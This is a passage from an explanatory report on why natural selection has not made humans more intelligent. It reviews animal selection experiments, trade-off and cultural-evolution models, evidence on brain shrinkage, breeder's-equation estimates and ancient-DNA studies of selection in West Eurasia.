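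Other abilities did not suffer. With plenty of food, the good learners survived to adulthood as often as unselected flies, grew as large and laid as many eggs when young. Kolss, Kraaijeveld and colleagues, in *No trade-off between learning ability and parasitoid resistance in Drosophila melanogaster*, exposed larvae to wasps that lay eggs inside them. The good learners sealed off 59.9 per cent of the wasp eggs and the unselected flies 54.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kawecki points out that wild flies hardly ever reach old age, so the shorter lifespan may matter little in nature.

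The poor performance in crowded vials is harder to dismiss. Still, a few dozen generations of selection can act only on variants the population already has. Over tens of thousands of generations, other variants that improve learning with fewer side effects might arise and spread.

### Large-brained guppies and quick mice

In a 2013 study, the biologist Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. They let pairs breed, weighed the parents' brains, and continued with the young of parents whose brains were unusually large or small for their bodies. After two generations, brains in the large-brained lines were about 9 per cent larger than those in the small-brained lines. Large-brained females were better at learning which of two numbers of symbols led to food, but large-brained males were not. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by 20 per cent in males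 and 8 per cent in females, and produced 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood.

The expensive-tissue hypothesis held within this one species, even though it failed in the comparison of 100 mammals. Other biologists questioned whether a single learning test could show that the fish were cleverer. The large-brained fish had fewer offspring in a comfortable aquarium, but in a later experiment with predators, the large-brained females survived better.

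Genetic engineering allows a cleaner test, because it changes one thing at a time. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, a part of the NMDA receptor. The receptor helps strengthen the connection between two neurons when both are active at once. NR2B keeps the receptor open for longer, which makes the connection easier to strengthen. Young animals naturally have more NR2B than adults. The altered mice were better at recognising objects they had seen before, remembering where they had received a shock, and finding a hidden platform in a pool. They also unlearned a fear sooner once it no longer served a purpose.

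Two years later, Feng Wei and colleagues found that such mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to the lasting pain of inflammation. Tsien's group replied that the mice might be learning about pain better, as they did about everything else, rather than feeling more of it. The experiments did not settle which was right. If the reply is correct, the side effect is part of the improvement and may be impossible to remove. Laboratory mice also have food, warmth and no predators, so researchers could easily have missed other drawbacks.

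Kahnau, Guenther and colleagues (2021), in *Lifetime Observation of Cognition and Physiological Parameters in Male Mice*, looked instead for drawbacks of using the brain. They followed 48 male mice until they died. A third had to solve a series of 51 puzzles to get water, while the others could drink freely. The puzzle-solvers grew less when young and attracted females less, but these effects did not last, and they lived as long as the others. When young, they also used less energy at rest, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This is some evidence that mental work has few drawbacks, but not that a greater capacity for it has few, because the researchers did not give any of the mice better brains.

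### Too much focus, too much memory

Hills and Hertwig made a more general argument in 2011, in response to enthusiasm about drugs that improve thinking. They asked why evolution had not already produced such improvements, including extra NMDA receptors (the evolutionary optimality challenge), and answered that mental abilities involve trade-offs both within a single task and between tasks.

Within a task, more of a mental trait can be worse. Imagine a woman picking berries, with a five-minute walk between bushes. The longer she stays at a bush, the fewer berries she finds per minute. If F(t) is the amount she has picked after t minutes and T is the walking time, she does best by leaving at the time t* for which

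F′(t*) = F(t*)/(t* + T).

The left side is the rate at which she is picking when she leaves, and the right side is her average rate including the walk. Hills and Hertwig draw the curve for F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and T = 5, which makes t* about 2.9. If she leaves after one minute, she gathers 28 per cent less per minute than she could, and if she stays for ten minutes, 36 per cent less. A graph of her success against her persistence is therefore an upside-down U. A drug that made her more persistent would help her if she tended to leave too soon and harm her if she already left at the right time.

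Some drug studies fit this prediction. In one that Hills and Hertwig cite, modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped weak performers at a word puzzle and made strong performers worse. Such studies are usually small, and the first result is weaker evidence than the second because people who already score near the top of a test have little room to improve.

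The inverted U applies to persistence, though, not intelligence. The berry-picker can leave a bush too early or too late, so she would do best if she could judge when it was no longer worth her time. The argument gives no reason to think that she could be too good at judging this. It therefore explains why evolution did not keep increasing people's focus, but not why it stopped improving their judgement.

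The other trade-off is between tasks. Suppose a brain divides a fixed amount of tissue between two abilities, and each ability equals the square root of its share. With half the tissue each, both abilities are 0.71. Moving to a 70–30 split raises the first to 0.84 and lowers the second to 0.55, so the loss is larger than the gain. Hills and Hertwig argue that evolution will have settled at the point where any further shift does more harm than good.

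Hills and Hertwig's examples vary in quality. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit but who had trouble recognising faces because every change of expression looked new to him. People with a large working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, are more likely to miss their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. This is a minor drawback, and it may just mean that they are better at ignoring things. Hills and Hertwig consider savants the clearest natural evidence that exceptional ability in one area can weaken others. They also cite a proposal that selection for intelligence made certain genetic diseases more common among Ashkenazi Jews, but this is disputed, and chance in a small founding population can explain the diseases without such selection.

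The square-root example works only because the amount of tissue is fixed. A change that made all the tissue work better would improve both abilities at once. Hills and Hertwig consider such a change possible but extremely unlikely.

### Whether ordinary people pay these costs

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, which is why psychologists can summarise the results in a single IQ score. If a gain in one ability usually weakened another, people with high scores on one test should tend to have low scores on another. The pattern is strong evidence against the idea that clever people's mental strengths generally bring mental weaknesses, though it doesn't rule out other drawbacks, such as worse health or a need for more food.

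The burdens of a larger brain are also very small at this scale. In people, brain volume and IQ have a correlation of only about 0.24, and the standard deviation of brain volume is around 10 per cent of the average. Someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, therefore typically has a brain about 5 per cent larger than average (2 × 0.24 × 10 = 4.8). It uses about 15 extra kilocalories a day, the energy in two almonds. If newborn heads differed in the same proportion, a head 9 centimetres across would be about 1.5 millimetres wider. Distances inside the brain would be less than 2 per cent longer.

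Natural selection can act on small disadvantages. If an active forager needs 2,500 kilocalories a day, an extra 15 is an increase of 0.6 per cent, and a steady difference of that size in surviving children would matter over a thousand generations. But a cleverer forager could make up the extra energy by finding one more berry for every 170. If intelligence helped at all in getting food, its energy needs should not have prevented it from spreading.

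The evidence mostly links higher intelligence to better health, not worse. A 2011 review of 16 long-term studies found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence tests when young had a 24 per cent lower risk of dying during the follow-up. Genetic variants associated with higher scores also tend to go with longer life and less attention-deficit disorder, but with somewhat more autism.

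The animal experiments are the best evidence that a more capable brain has drawbacks. The larger-brained guppies had brains only about 9 per cent bigger than the others', roughly the difference between two ordinary people, yet they had smaller guts and fewer young. The flies, which were selected for learning ability rather than brain size, did worse in crowded vials. Guppies and flies are very distant relatives of ours, but these are the only experiments in this report that raised learning ability or brain size by selection and then measured the harm, whereas studies of people can only compare those who happen to differ.

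Such comparisons can hide a real trade-off. A family that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but families with large houses usually also have expensive cars, because they have more money. In the same way, people who carry fewer harmful mutations or had a healthier childhood may be both cleverer and fitter than average, even if some genes improve the brain but harm the body. The genetic differences common among people today are also a biased sample, because selection has had time to remove variants with serious drawbacks. The remaining variants have only small drawbacks, but a much larger gain in intelligence might still have serious ones.

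The known costs therefore explain much of why evolution did not give people brains twice the size. They do little to explain why it did not make the average person as clever as someone with an IQ of 130, whose brain is nearly the same size and needs only two almonds' worth of extra energy a day. Either that change has a cost nobody has found, or something else prevented it. Cleverer people may not have left more descendants, or selection may have lacked the right genetic variants.

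## Why a cleverer individual may not leave more descendants

Intelligence can be extremely useful and still not spread if clever people get no more of the benefit than anyone else. Their neighbours may copy their ideas, or may distrust them for being clever. Selection could then fail to favour intelligence, or could act against it, even if a better brain had no physical drawbacks.

### Inventions that everyone copies

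Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the woman with the better fishing net raised everyone's fitness in her village from 1.00 to 1.02, but lost 0.01 of her own in the process. She ends up at 1.01, about 1 per cent behind the neighbours who copied her (1.01/1.02 = 0.99). A better invention would still leave her behind. If the net had raised everyone's fitness to 1.50, she would be at 1.49.

Economists call such a thing a public good, because everyone can use it no matter who produced it. Knowledge is an especially clear case. *Cultural evolution with uncertain provision of learning resources* gives the example of Pythagoras's theorem. Few people have proved it, but someone who has only been told the theorem can get the same answer with much less effort.

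The example leaves out the benefits that the woman's intelligence brings only to her. Someone clever enough to design a net probably also finds more fish and has fewer accidents. If those advantages added more than 0.01 to her fitness, she would leave more descendants than her neighbours even though they all copied the net. The neighbours might also reward her. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* describes a model in which people gain from being listened to as well as from being well informed, and benefit from listening to people with original opinions. Copying can therefore cancel selection for inventiveness fairly easily, but it cancels selection for intelligence only if the private benefits of intelligence are small.

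Competition between villages could also help inventiveness spread. Suppose that one village in ten has an inventor and the others never hear of the net. Average fitness across the region is then about 1.002, below the inventors' 1.01. Each inventor is less fit than her own neighbours, but inventiveness still becomes more common in the region because the villages with nets grow faster.

This works only if the other villages don't copy the net and the inventor's village has room to grow. If every village soon has nets, everyone except the inventors is at 1.02, and the inventors are behind in every village. If the land can support only a fixed number of people in each village, the extra children die or fail to find a place, and the inventor's descendants compete only with those of her neighbours.

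If inventing lowered the inventor's fitness by 0.03 instead of 0.01, the inventor would be at 0.99, below even the people without nets. Inventiveness could then spread only if inventive people lived near one another and so gained from each other's inventions as well as their own. In villages of 50 where every invention adds another 0.02 to everyone's fitness, an inventor's neighbours would need to be only about one percentage point more likely than other people's neighbours to be inventors. The difference would easily be that large in villages made up of relatives.

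Selection between groups would have favoured inventiveness most if ideas had stayed in the villages where people thought of them. This is the harder requirement, because humans are unusually good at spreading ideas. Hunter-gatherers move often between camps, and the Polar Inuit took up the migrants' kayaks and bows at once.

### Copiers and learners

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used an imaginary animal called the snerdwump to work out how far copying will spread and how it affects the population. The model works as follows, with illustrative numbers put into his formulas.

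1. The environment is always in one of two states, and a different behaviour suits each. The right behaviour gives a fitness of 2 and the wrong one 0, so an animal that guesses averages 1.
2. Learners find out the current state for themselves and are always right. The effort costs them 0.7, so their fitness is 1.3.
3. Copiers do what a randomly chosen member of the previous generation did, which costs them nothing.
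4. In each generation there is a 20 per cent chance that something disturbs the environment, after which either state is equally likely. Older information is then no better than a guess.

The first copiers have almost nobody but learners to copy. They have an 80 per cent chance of getting information that is still good and a 20 per cent chance of getting a guess, so their fitness is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. That is better than 1.3, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and the information gets older. If p is the proportion of copiers, their fitness is

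1 + 0.8(1 − p)/(1 − 0.8p).

| Proportion of copiers | Fitness of a learner | Fitness of a copier | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 1.30 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| 80% | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| 89.3% | 1.30 | 1.30 | **1.30** |
| 100% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Copying stops spreading when 89.3 per cent of the population are copiers, because copiers then do no better than learners. At that point, the average copied behaviour was worked out about nine generations earlier, and only 69 per cent of the population is doing the right thing, whereas everyone would be if nobody copied. The effort that copiers save exactly makes up for their mistakes, so average fitness is 1.30, the same as before copying existed. Average fitness would be highest with a little under 60 per cent copiers, but copiers still do better than learners at that point, so selection keeps increasing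 their share.

This result, known as Rogers's paradox, is about the value of copying, and it only partly supports the idea that selection does not favour intelligence. Suppose working things out reduced a cleverer learner's fitness by 0.5 instead of 0.7. Her fitness would be 1.5 in a population where everyone else had 1.3, so learners like her would spread. Copiers would eventually settle at 75 per cent of the population, also with a fitness of 1.5. The cleverer learners would then have no advantage over copiers, but they would already have replaced the duller learners. In this model, selection makes learners rare without making them less intelligent.

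Rogers said that if human culture is useful, the reason must be something his model omits, and he listed four candidates. The snerdwumps in his model don't prefer to copy successful individuals or behaviours that work well. They don't improve what they copy, so information only decays. They also can't choose between copying and learning according to how good the available information is.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed a solution based on the last of these. A critical learner copies first, checks whether the behaviour works, and works out a better one only if it doesn't. With the numbers above, and if checking doesn't reduce fitness, everyone in a population of critical learners ends up doing the right thing. The environment changes state in only one generation in ten, because half of all disturbances leave it as it was. A critical learner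 therefore loses the 0.7 for working out a behaviour only a tenth of the time, and has a fitness of 1.93. A pure copier in the same population would have a fitness of 1.80, so pure copying could not spread.

The correction matters for intelligence as well as culture. It takes judgement to notice that a copied method has stopped working, and the person who has that judgement is the first to benefit from it.

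Choosing whom to copy also helps, but perhaps only to a limited extent. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* presents a model in which copying people who resemble oneself makes shared knowledge more accurate up to a ceiling, and selection can keep favouring copying after that ceiling is reached. Rogers's model leaves out improving on what one copies, which may be its most important omission for humans because such improvement is the basis of cumulative culture. Rogers's model describes rats better. Boyd and Richerson (1996) report that young rats come to prefer foods they smell on another rat's fur, but that this never leads to anything a rat could not have learned alone.

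### Distrust of clever people

In 2003 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, and the economist Robin Hanson discussed on a mailing list whether being clever could be a social handicap. Dai imagined people who meet repeatedly in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 2. If one cheats, the cheat gains 3 and the victim loses 10. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Other people hear about half of the meetings and refuse to cooperate with known cheats, so honest people normally do better.

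Now suppose that a few clever people can predict which meetings will stay secret. They gain by cheating in those meetings, and if everyone knows who they are, everyone expects them to cheat. An ordinary person who cooperates with a clever one loses 4 on average (half of 2 minus half of 10), so ordinary people are better off refusing to deal with them. The clever can then cooperate only with one another, and only when the meeting is public. If they are a tenth of the population, ordinary people average about 1.8 per meeting and clever people about 0.1.

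In this game people suffer from being known to be clever, so they would do very well if they could hide it. Dai thought they would have to act stupid nearly all the time, which would give up most of the benefits of being clever. Hanson (2003) replied that people could be clever in some areas and truly stupid in others. He thought people had evolved this way because those who only pretended to be stupid often got caught. His example was economics, which he believed most people find hard because thinking clearly about it would threaten their cherished beliefs about society. Economists can think clearly about it, and he said that other people are wary of them, with some justification.

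The exchange produced a consistent story but very little evidence. Hanson pointed to experiments in which economists were less cooperative than other people, but economists also differ in training and interests as well as ability. His account also explains blind spots better than it explains a low general level of intelligence. He himself thought that the demands intelligence places on the body and the difficulty of producing it were enough to explain why people are not smarter.

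Later experiments count against the idea that clever people are generally worse partners. In 2019 the economist Eugenio Proto and colleagues reported on repeated games of this kind, played in groups sorted by IQ score. The groups cooperated about equally often at first, but the higher-scoring ones came to cooperate much more. However, Dai's clever players cheat in secret, which nobody in those games could do.

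### Whether human-like intelligence usually backfires

*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* (Arold, 2021) starts from the fact that only one species has ever built an advanced technological society. Flight, echolocation and the return of land animals to the sea each evolved several times, and Arold argues that human-like intelligence was not much harder to evolve. The human brain is roughly a scaled-up monkey brain, and changing the activity of a single gene in mice is enough to produce a primate-like increase in the cells that give rise to neurons. Many species use tools, live in complicated societies or learn from one another. Arold concludes that human-like intelligence normally does its owners more harm than good, and that selection sooner or later removes it.

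Arold proposes three kinds of harm from intelligence. The individual harm is mental illness, which affects about one person in four, according to a World Health Organization figure he cites. His example of social harm is the capuchin monkey, which is clever and quarrelsome. Fights with other capuchins are their most common cause of death. The environmental harm comes from using up food. Long-tailed macaques on islands in Thailand open shellfish with stones so efficiently that they are running out of shellfish. He speculates that human ancestors escaped some of the social harm because they lived far apart, at about ten people per hundred square kilometres.

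The premise that human-like intelligence could easily have evolved is the weakest part of the argument. The ingredients of such intelligence may each be fairly common even if their combination is extremely rare. If five independent ingredients each occurred in one species in twenty, only one species in 3.2 million would have all five. Arold acknowledges that nobody can calculate the real odds.

The macaques are also poor evidence of selection against intelligence. When the shellfish run out, every monkey goes hungry, including those that never learned to use a stone. Until then, the best tool-user may still eat more than its neighbours. Intelligence could therefore ruin a group while selection within the group still favoured it, which is the reverse of what happened to the woman with the net. The forum post *Intelligence as a bad* similarly compares intelligence to pollution, which benefits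 the polluter and harms everyone else.

The writer James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, defends a more extreme view that few others share. He believes group life limits intelligence, because cleverer animals are better at cheating and large groups give them more opportunities. Baboon groups can reach a couple of hundred, while groups of the cleverer chimpanzees rarely exceed a hundred. Humans got past this limit when language let them cooperate with thousands of strangers. After that, he says, culture held groups together and natural selection had nothing left to act on, so no natural species anywhere can become more intelligent than humans.

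Primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, contrary to Miles's comparison of baboons with chimpanzees. Culture doesn't stop selection, because heritable differences can still affect how many children people raise. The claim about the rest of the universe is based on one species on one planet.

### Rivals, partners and mates

In other theories, intelligence spread mainly because of social life. In Humphrey's ratchet, for example, each individual needs more cunning as its rivals become more cunning. McNally and colleagues tested a related idea in a simulation where clever individuals could gain from cooperating as well as from cheating. Each of 50 individuals had a small artificial neural network (a simple imitation of a brain), with up to ten units for calculation and ten for memory. Each extra unit reduced fitness. Every individual played repeated games against all the others.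 The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each of two games, with 50,000 generations in each run.

Individuals evolved strategies that depended on what their partners did, such as cooperating until a partner had cheated more than once. Such strategies need memory, so selection favoured larger networks, most strongly when cooperation was starting to spread. In one game, where partners share the benefits of working together as hunters do, the spread of these strategies favoured still larger networks.

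The pressure rose and fell in a cycle. Once nearly everyone cooperated, individuals who always cooperated could do well with no network. Cheats could then exploit them, and the cycle began again. In the other game, where one player bears the whole burden of helping another, larger networks also went with slightly less cooperation. The main difference from Dai's game is that these individuals judged partners by what they did, whereas Dai's judged them by how clever they were known to be. A clever person with a good record could prosper among these individuals but not among Dai's.

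Intelligence might also spread because it attracts mates. Barou‐Dagues and Dubois (2022), in *Exploring the interplay between natural and intersexual selection*, simulated 100 males that had to solve a problem to reach food and 100 females that could inspect them before choosing a partner. A male's success at finding food determined how many young the pair raised. Without mate choice, ability made little difference when food was plentiful and the breeding season long, because even slow males found enough. Female choice favoured the faster problem-solvers in nearly all conditions, except when the season was short and cognition had large drawbacks.

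In the simulation, each male feeds his own young with what he finds, so only his family benefits from his ability. Sons also inherit their father's ability exactly, which makes selection far more effective than it would be in nature.

### Clever animals in the wild

Researchers can test whether intelligence increases fitness by giving wild animals a learning or memory task and then recording their survival or reproduction. *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of 26 species, which reported 211 relationships between task performance and a measure of fitness. Of these, 149 (71 per cent) were not statistically significant. In the rest, better performance was associated with higher fitness in 48 cases and lower fitness in 14.

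At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce about 11 significant results in 211 tests, about half in each direction. The 48 positive results are far more than that, but they probably overstate the benefit. Journals have tended to reject studies that find no effect, and the larger studies in the review were less likely to find one. Almost 70 per cent of the significant relationships applied only in some cases, such as to one sex. Madden and colleagues could only count results, because the studies varied too much to combine into a single estimate of the effect's size.

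The many results that were not significant are only weak evidence that intelligence doesn't matter, because selection can act on a 1 per cent advantage in fitness, which researchers would struggle to detect. If half of the ordinary animals survive the year, a 1 per cent advantage means that 50.5 per cent of the clever ones do. Researchers would have to follow nearly 160,000 animals of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

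Cognitive ability was more likely to be significantly related to survival than to reproduction. Madden and colleagues suggest that this is partly because researchers measured reproduction so poorly. None of the studies counted an animal's offspring over its whole life, and the best counted the young it raised in a single year. Broad abilities such as problem-solving were also more likely than narrow ones to be related to fitness. This gives slight support to the idea that general intelligence is useful, but only 17 of the 211 relationships involved a measure of overall ability, and 153 of the 211 were from studies of birds.

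Individual studies show why the overall results are so mixed. In a study of great tits near Oxford, published in 2012, females that could solve a problem to get food laid more eggs but deserted their nests more often after researchers trapped them. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Pheasants that were slow to unlearn an association survived longer after release than quick ones, perhaps because a bird that changes its habits readily takes more risks.

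Large brains look more beneficial in comparisons between species. In 2007 the biologist Daniel Sol and colleagues compared adult death rates in 236 species of bird and found that species with larger brains for their body size had lower death rates. They took this as support for the idea that large brains help animals survive new dangers and shortages. Causation could also run the other way, because only a long-lived species has time to grow a large brain slowly.

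Even if large brains keep birds alive, a cleverer bird may not leave more descendants than others of its species. Species that live longer usually have fewer young. A macaw can live for decades and raises one or two chicks at a time, while a blue tit seldom lives more than a few years and lays about ten eggs, yet both populations can remain stable.

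## Whether selection on human intelligence stopped

The argument from missing selection depends on human intelligence having reached a stable level. If intelligence was still rising until recently, evolution may simply not have had enough time to make people smarter.

### Whether humans are barely clever enough

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are about the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. If intelligence rose slowly in the human line, and people built a civilisation as soon as they were clever enough, they would still be close to the minimum today, because a few thousand years is a short time in evolution. A forum post, *How minimal is our intelligence?*, credits a similar idea to the writer Gwern. The idea would help explain why people find many of civilisation's problems hard, since a species that found them easy would probably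 have built a civilisation earlier.

The post argues that climate, rather than intelligence, determined when the first cities appeared. A city needs food that can be stored for bad years, which in the Near East meant wheat and barley, and farmers could not rely on such crops until the climate settled after the last ice age. Brains had reached modern size well over a hundred thousand years before that. Climate also explains why people in the Near East, China and Mexico all began farming within a few thousand years of one another, although their ancestors had lived apart for tens of thousands of years. The end of the ice age affected them all, whereas they are unlikely to have separately crossed a threshold of intelligence at almost the same time.

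Climate can't be the whole explanation, since nobody is known to have farmed during the previous warm period, roughly 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. The post argues that diet prevented farming then, because people had not yet evolved the ability to make enough of a fatty acid the brain needs and so had to live near fish. This is speculative. People may instead have known too little, or their brains may still have been organised differently from ours. But if they were already clever enough to start a civilisation, Bostrom is wrong that people did so as soon as their brains allowed it, and they had about 100,000 years to become cleverer still.

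### How fast selection could have worked

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, gives a rough idea of how much selection could have changed intelligence in that time. R is the change in the average per generation, S is the parents' advantage over the whole population, and h² is heritability. R and S are measured here in standard deviations of 15 IQ points. Studies of twins and families usually put the heritability of adult IQ at 0.5 or higher.

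Suppose h² is 0.5 and S is 0.02, so that parents, weighted by how many children they have, average 0.3 IQ points above the population. Average IQ then rises by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation in 100 generations. At 28 years per generation, that is 2,800 years. An S of 0.02 requires only that people with an IQ of 115 average 2.04 surviving children for every 2 left by people with an IQ of 100.

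| Extra surviving children per standard deviation of intelligence | S | R per generation | Time to rise one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 56,000 years |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 11,200 years |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2,800 years |

Even the weakest selection in the table would have raised average IQ by 27 points in 100,000 years. Lack of time, one of the exceptions that Bostrom and Sandberg allow, is therefore a poor explanation for why people are not cleverer. It is a better explanation when a trait depends on a single new mutation, which starts in one person and takes thousands of generations to spread. Selection on intelligence acts on thousands of variants that are already common, and each needs to become only slightly more common.

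But the calculation holds only if selection favours intelligence in every generation and h² stays near 0.5. In the past, h² may have been lower because hunger and childhood disease accounted for more of the differences between people. Intelligence must also be the reason for the extra children. If well-fed children grow up both cleverer and more fertile, parents will be cleverer than average, but their children will inherit none of the advantage that came from food. And if the genes that raise intelligence also do harm in other ways, average intelligence will rise more slowly or not at all.

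Fossils show that human brains grew far more slowly than was possible. Average brain volume rose from about 825 millilitres in *Homo ergaster* to about 1,500 in early *Homo sapiens*, an increase of nearly five standard deviations, measured by today's variation, in roughly 50,000 generations. The average rate was about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, a hundredth of the rate in the example. Brain size is only a stand-in for intelligence, but its slow growth suggests that selection for it was very weak, often reversed, or mostly cancelled by drawbacks.

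Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, gives evidence of frequent reversals. He estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about as fast as living animals change in field studies. If every change had been an increase, brains would have grown by a standard deviation in seven generations, so the increases and decreases must have nearly cancelled out. He also finds that brain size hardly changed between 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago. This fits poorly with the steadier growth that Püschel and colleagues found, but a long average increase in either study could have included many short reversals.

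### Whether brains have shrunk

Some researchers think that human brains have shrunk since the ice age. In 2021 the palaeoanthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 987 skulls of humans and their relatives, the oldest nearly ten million years old, to find when the trend in brain size changed. They concluded that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They proposed that people in complex societies could rely on what others knew, and so could manage with smaller brains that used less energy. They compared this with ants, whose brains have grown in some species and shrunk in others as their societies became more complex.

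Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, objected that the skulls could not support such a precise date. Only 23 came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and they were from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. Another 578 were from the last hundred years. When they analyzed only modern human skulls and averaged those from each century, Villmoare and Grabowski found no change, and they concluded that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

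In reply, DeSilva's team pointed out in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century can give one skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They removed a disputed nineteenth-century collection, added skulls from the missing period and still found a decrease. *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the ice age averaged 1,458 millilitres. Skulls from the last 3,000 years averaged 117 to 159 millilitres smaller than all earlier ones, depending on which modern average the team used. They also listed 19 studies from about 90 years of research that had reported shrinkage, by an average of 8.5 per cent.

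The reply makes a good case that brains shrank, but a weaker case for when they did. If brains had shrunk 10,000 years ago and then stayed the same size, the average skull from the last 3,000 years would still be smaller than the average of all earlier skulls. The samples could also differ in sex or body size, though *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that the decrease is larger than smaller bodies alone would explain. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model in which brains shrink by only about 20 grams, starting around 180,000 years ago, so the model matches neither the size nor the date of the fossil decrease.

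Even if the decrease in brain volume is real, people may not have become much less intelligent. The decrease is about one standard deviation, and brain volume correlates with IQ at only about 0.24 among people today. If the same relationship held over time, people would have lost three or four IQ points.

### Why people still differ

Genetic differences between clever and less clever people can persist even if selection favours intelligence, partly because they come from thousands of variants with tiny effects. If 22,500 variants each came in two equally common versions, one of which added 0.1 IQ points per copy, together they would produce a heritability of 0.5. With S at 0.02, the average would rise by 15 points in 100 generations, but each helpful version would rise only from 50 to about 50.3 per cent of copies, so people would differ from one another almost exactly as much as before.

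New mutations also keep adding differences. The psychologists Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller argued in *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* (2007) that this is the main reason people still differ genetically in intelligence. Very many genes affect the brain, so many mutations can damage it. Selection removes harmful mutations slowly while new ones keep arising, until they are removed as fast as they arise. Biologists call this steady state mutation–selection balance.

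If a mutation disables a gene in a fraction u of copies per generation, and each disabled copy lowers its carrier's fitness by s, the disabled version settles at a frequency of about u/s. If u is 1 in 100,000 and s is 1 per cent, one copy in a thousand is disabled. If 5,000 genes affect intelligence in this way, the average person carries ten disabled copies, two-thirds of people carry between about seven and thirteen, and a very few, by luck, carry only two or three. In each generation, new mutations add 0.1 disabled copies per person, and selection removes the same number, 1 per cent of ten.

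In this example, selection favours intelligence in every generation, but the average never rises. If selection stopped, people would gradually become less intelligent as mutations accumulated. The lack of any increase would therefore not show that intelligence is useless.

Genetic studies support part of this account. Common variants explain roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation in intelligence test scores. Family studies attribute half or more to genes, so rare variants may explain some of the difference. In 2023 Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues identified eight genes in which rare variants have large effects on adult cognitive function. A 2022 study by Eugene Gardner and colleagues found that men with more damaging variants in essential genes were more likely to be childless, apparently partly because the variants affect cognition and behaviour. However, strong selection should keep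 harmful variants rare, so mutation–selection balance explains the rare variants better than the common ones. Many common variants may affect fitness too little for selection to matter much.

### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

DNA from ancient skeletons gives more direct evidence, because researchers can see which variants became more common. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the neighbouring Near East during the last 18,000 years, together with 6,438 modern people. Migration was the main difficulty, because when farmers moved into a region of hunter-gatherers, many variants became more or less common there without any selection. Akbari and colleagues therefore tested whether knowing when someone lived helped predict whether that person carried a variant, after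 accounting for how closely the person was related to everyone else in the sample.

To study traits that depend on many genes, the researchers used polygenic scores, which add up a person's genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. The average score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The scores for household income and years of schooling rose by 1.12 and 0.63. Most of the change came before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend then faded towards zero. The researchers had to leave out between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before the three trends lost statistical significance, so no small group of genes was responsible.

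A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score corresponds to a much smaller rise in intelligence. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* reports that variants from a study of 269,867 people explain about 5.2 per cent of the variation in intelligence. If Akbari and colleagues' score were equally accurate, the increase would predict a gain of about 2.5 IQ points (0.74 × √0.052 × 15). The true genetic change could have been larger, because variants missing from the score may have shifted too, or smaller, because the score's weights may be wrong for ancient people.

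Migration can easily produce false results in this kind of research. In 2019 two groups showed that much of the earlier evidence for selection on height in Europe came from differences in ancestry that researchers had not fully removed. Akbari and colleagues also found a very large trend in the height score that disappeared after they corrected for ancestry. The schooling trend remained after the correction. It also appeared when they used weights from studies of East Asian people, whose patterns of ancestry could not have produced a false trend in West Eurasia. It was weaker when they used weights from comparisons within families.

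The trend is therefore probably real, but selection for intelligence may not have caused it. Selection could not have acted directly on intelligence test scores or household income in the modern sense, because neither existed 8,000 years ago. Many of the variants linked to higher test scores and more schooling are also linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on how the body stores and uses energy. When Akbari and colleagues separated the part of schooling linked to cognitive ability from the part linked to other traits, such as persistence, both parts showed selection, and they could not tell which had mattered more. The genetic score for brain volume showed no trend. If brains did shrink in this period, either the score missed the genetic change or something else, such as diet, was responsible.

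Other ancient-DNA studies give reason for caution. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* found that scores related to cognition stayed level or fell slightly between the early Upper Palaeolithic, over 40,000 years ago, and the arrival of farming. Most of that period is earlier than the rise that Akbari and colleagues reported, so both findings could be right. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, avoided some false signals by identifying the variants linked to a trait in one population and testing for selection only in others. They tested no cognitive trait, but they found that selection had kept the genetic risk of type 2 diabetes steady in those other populations, whereas Akbari and colleagues saw signs that it had fallen in West Eurasia.

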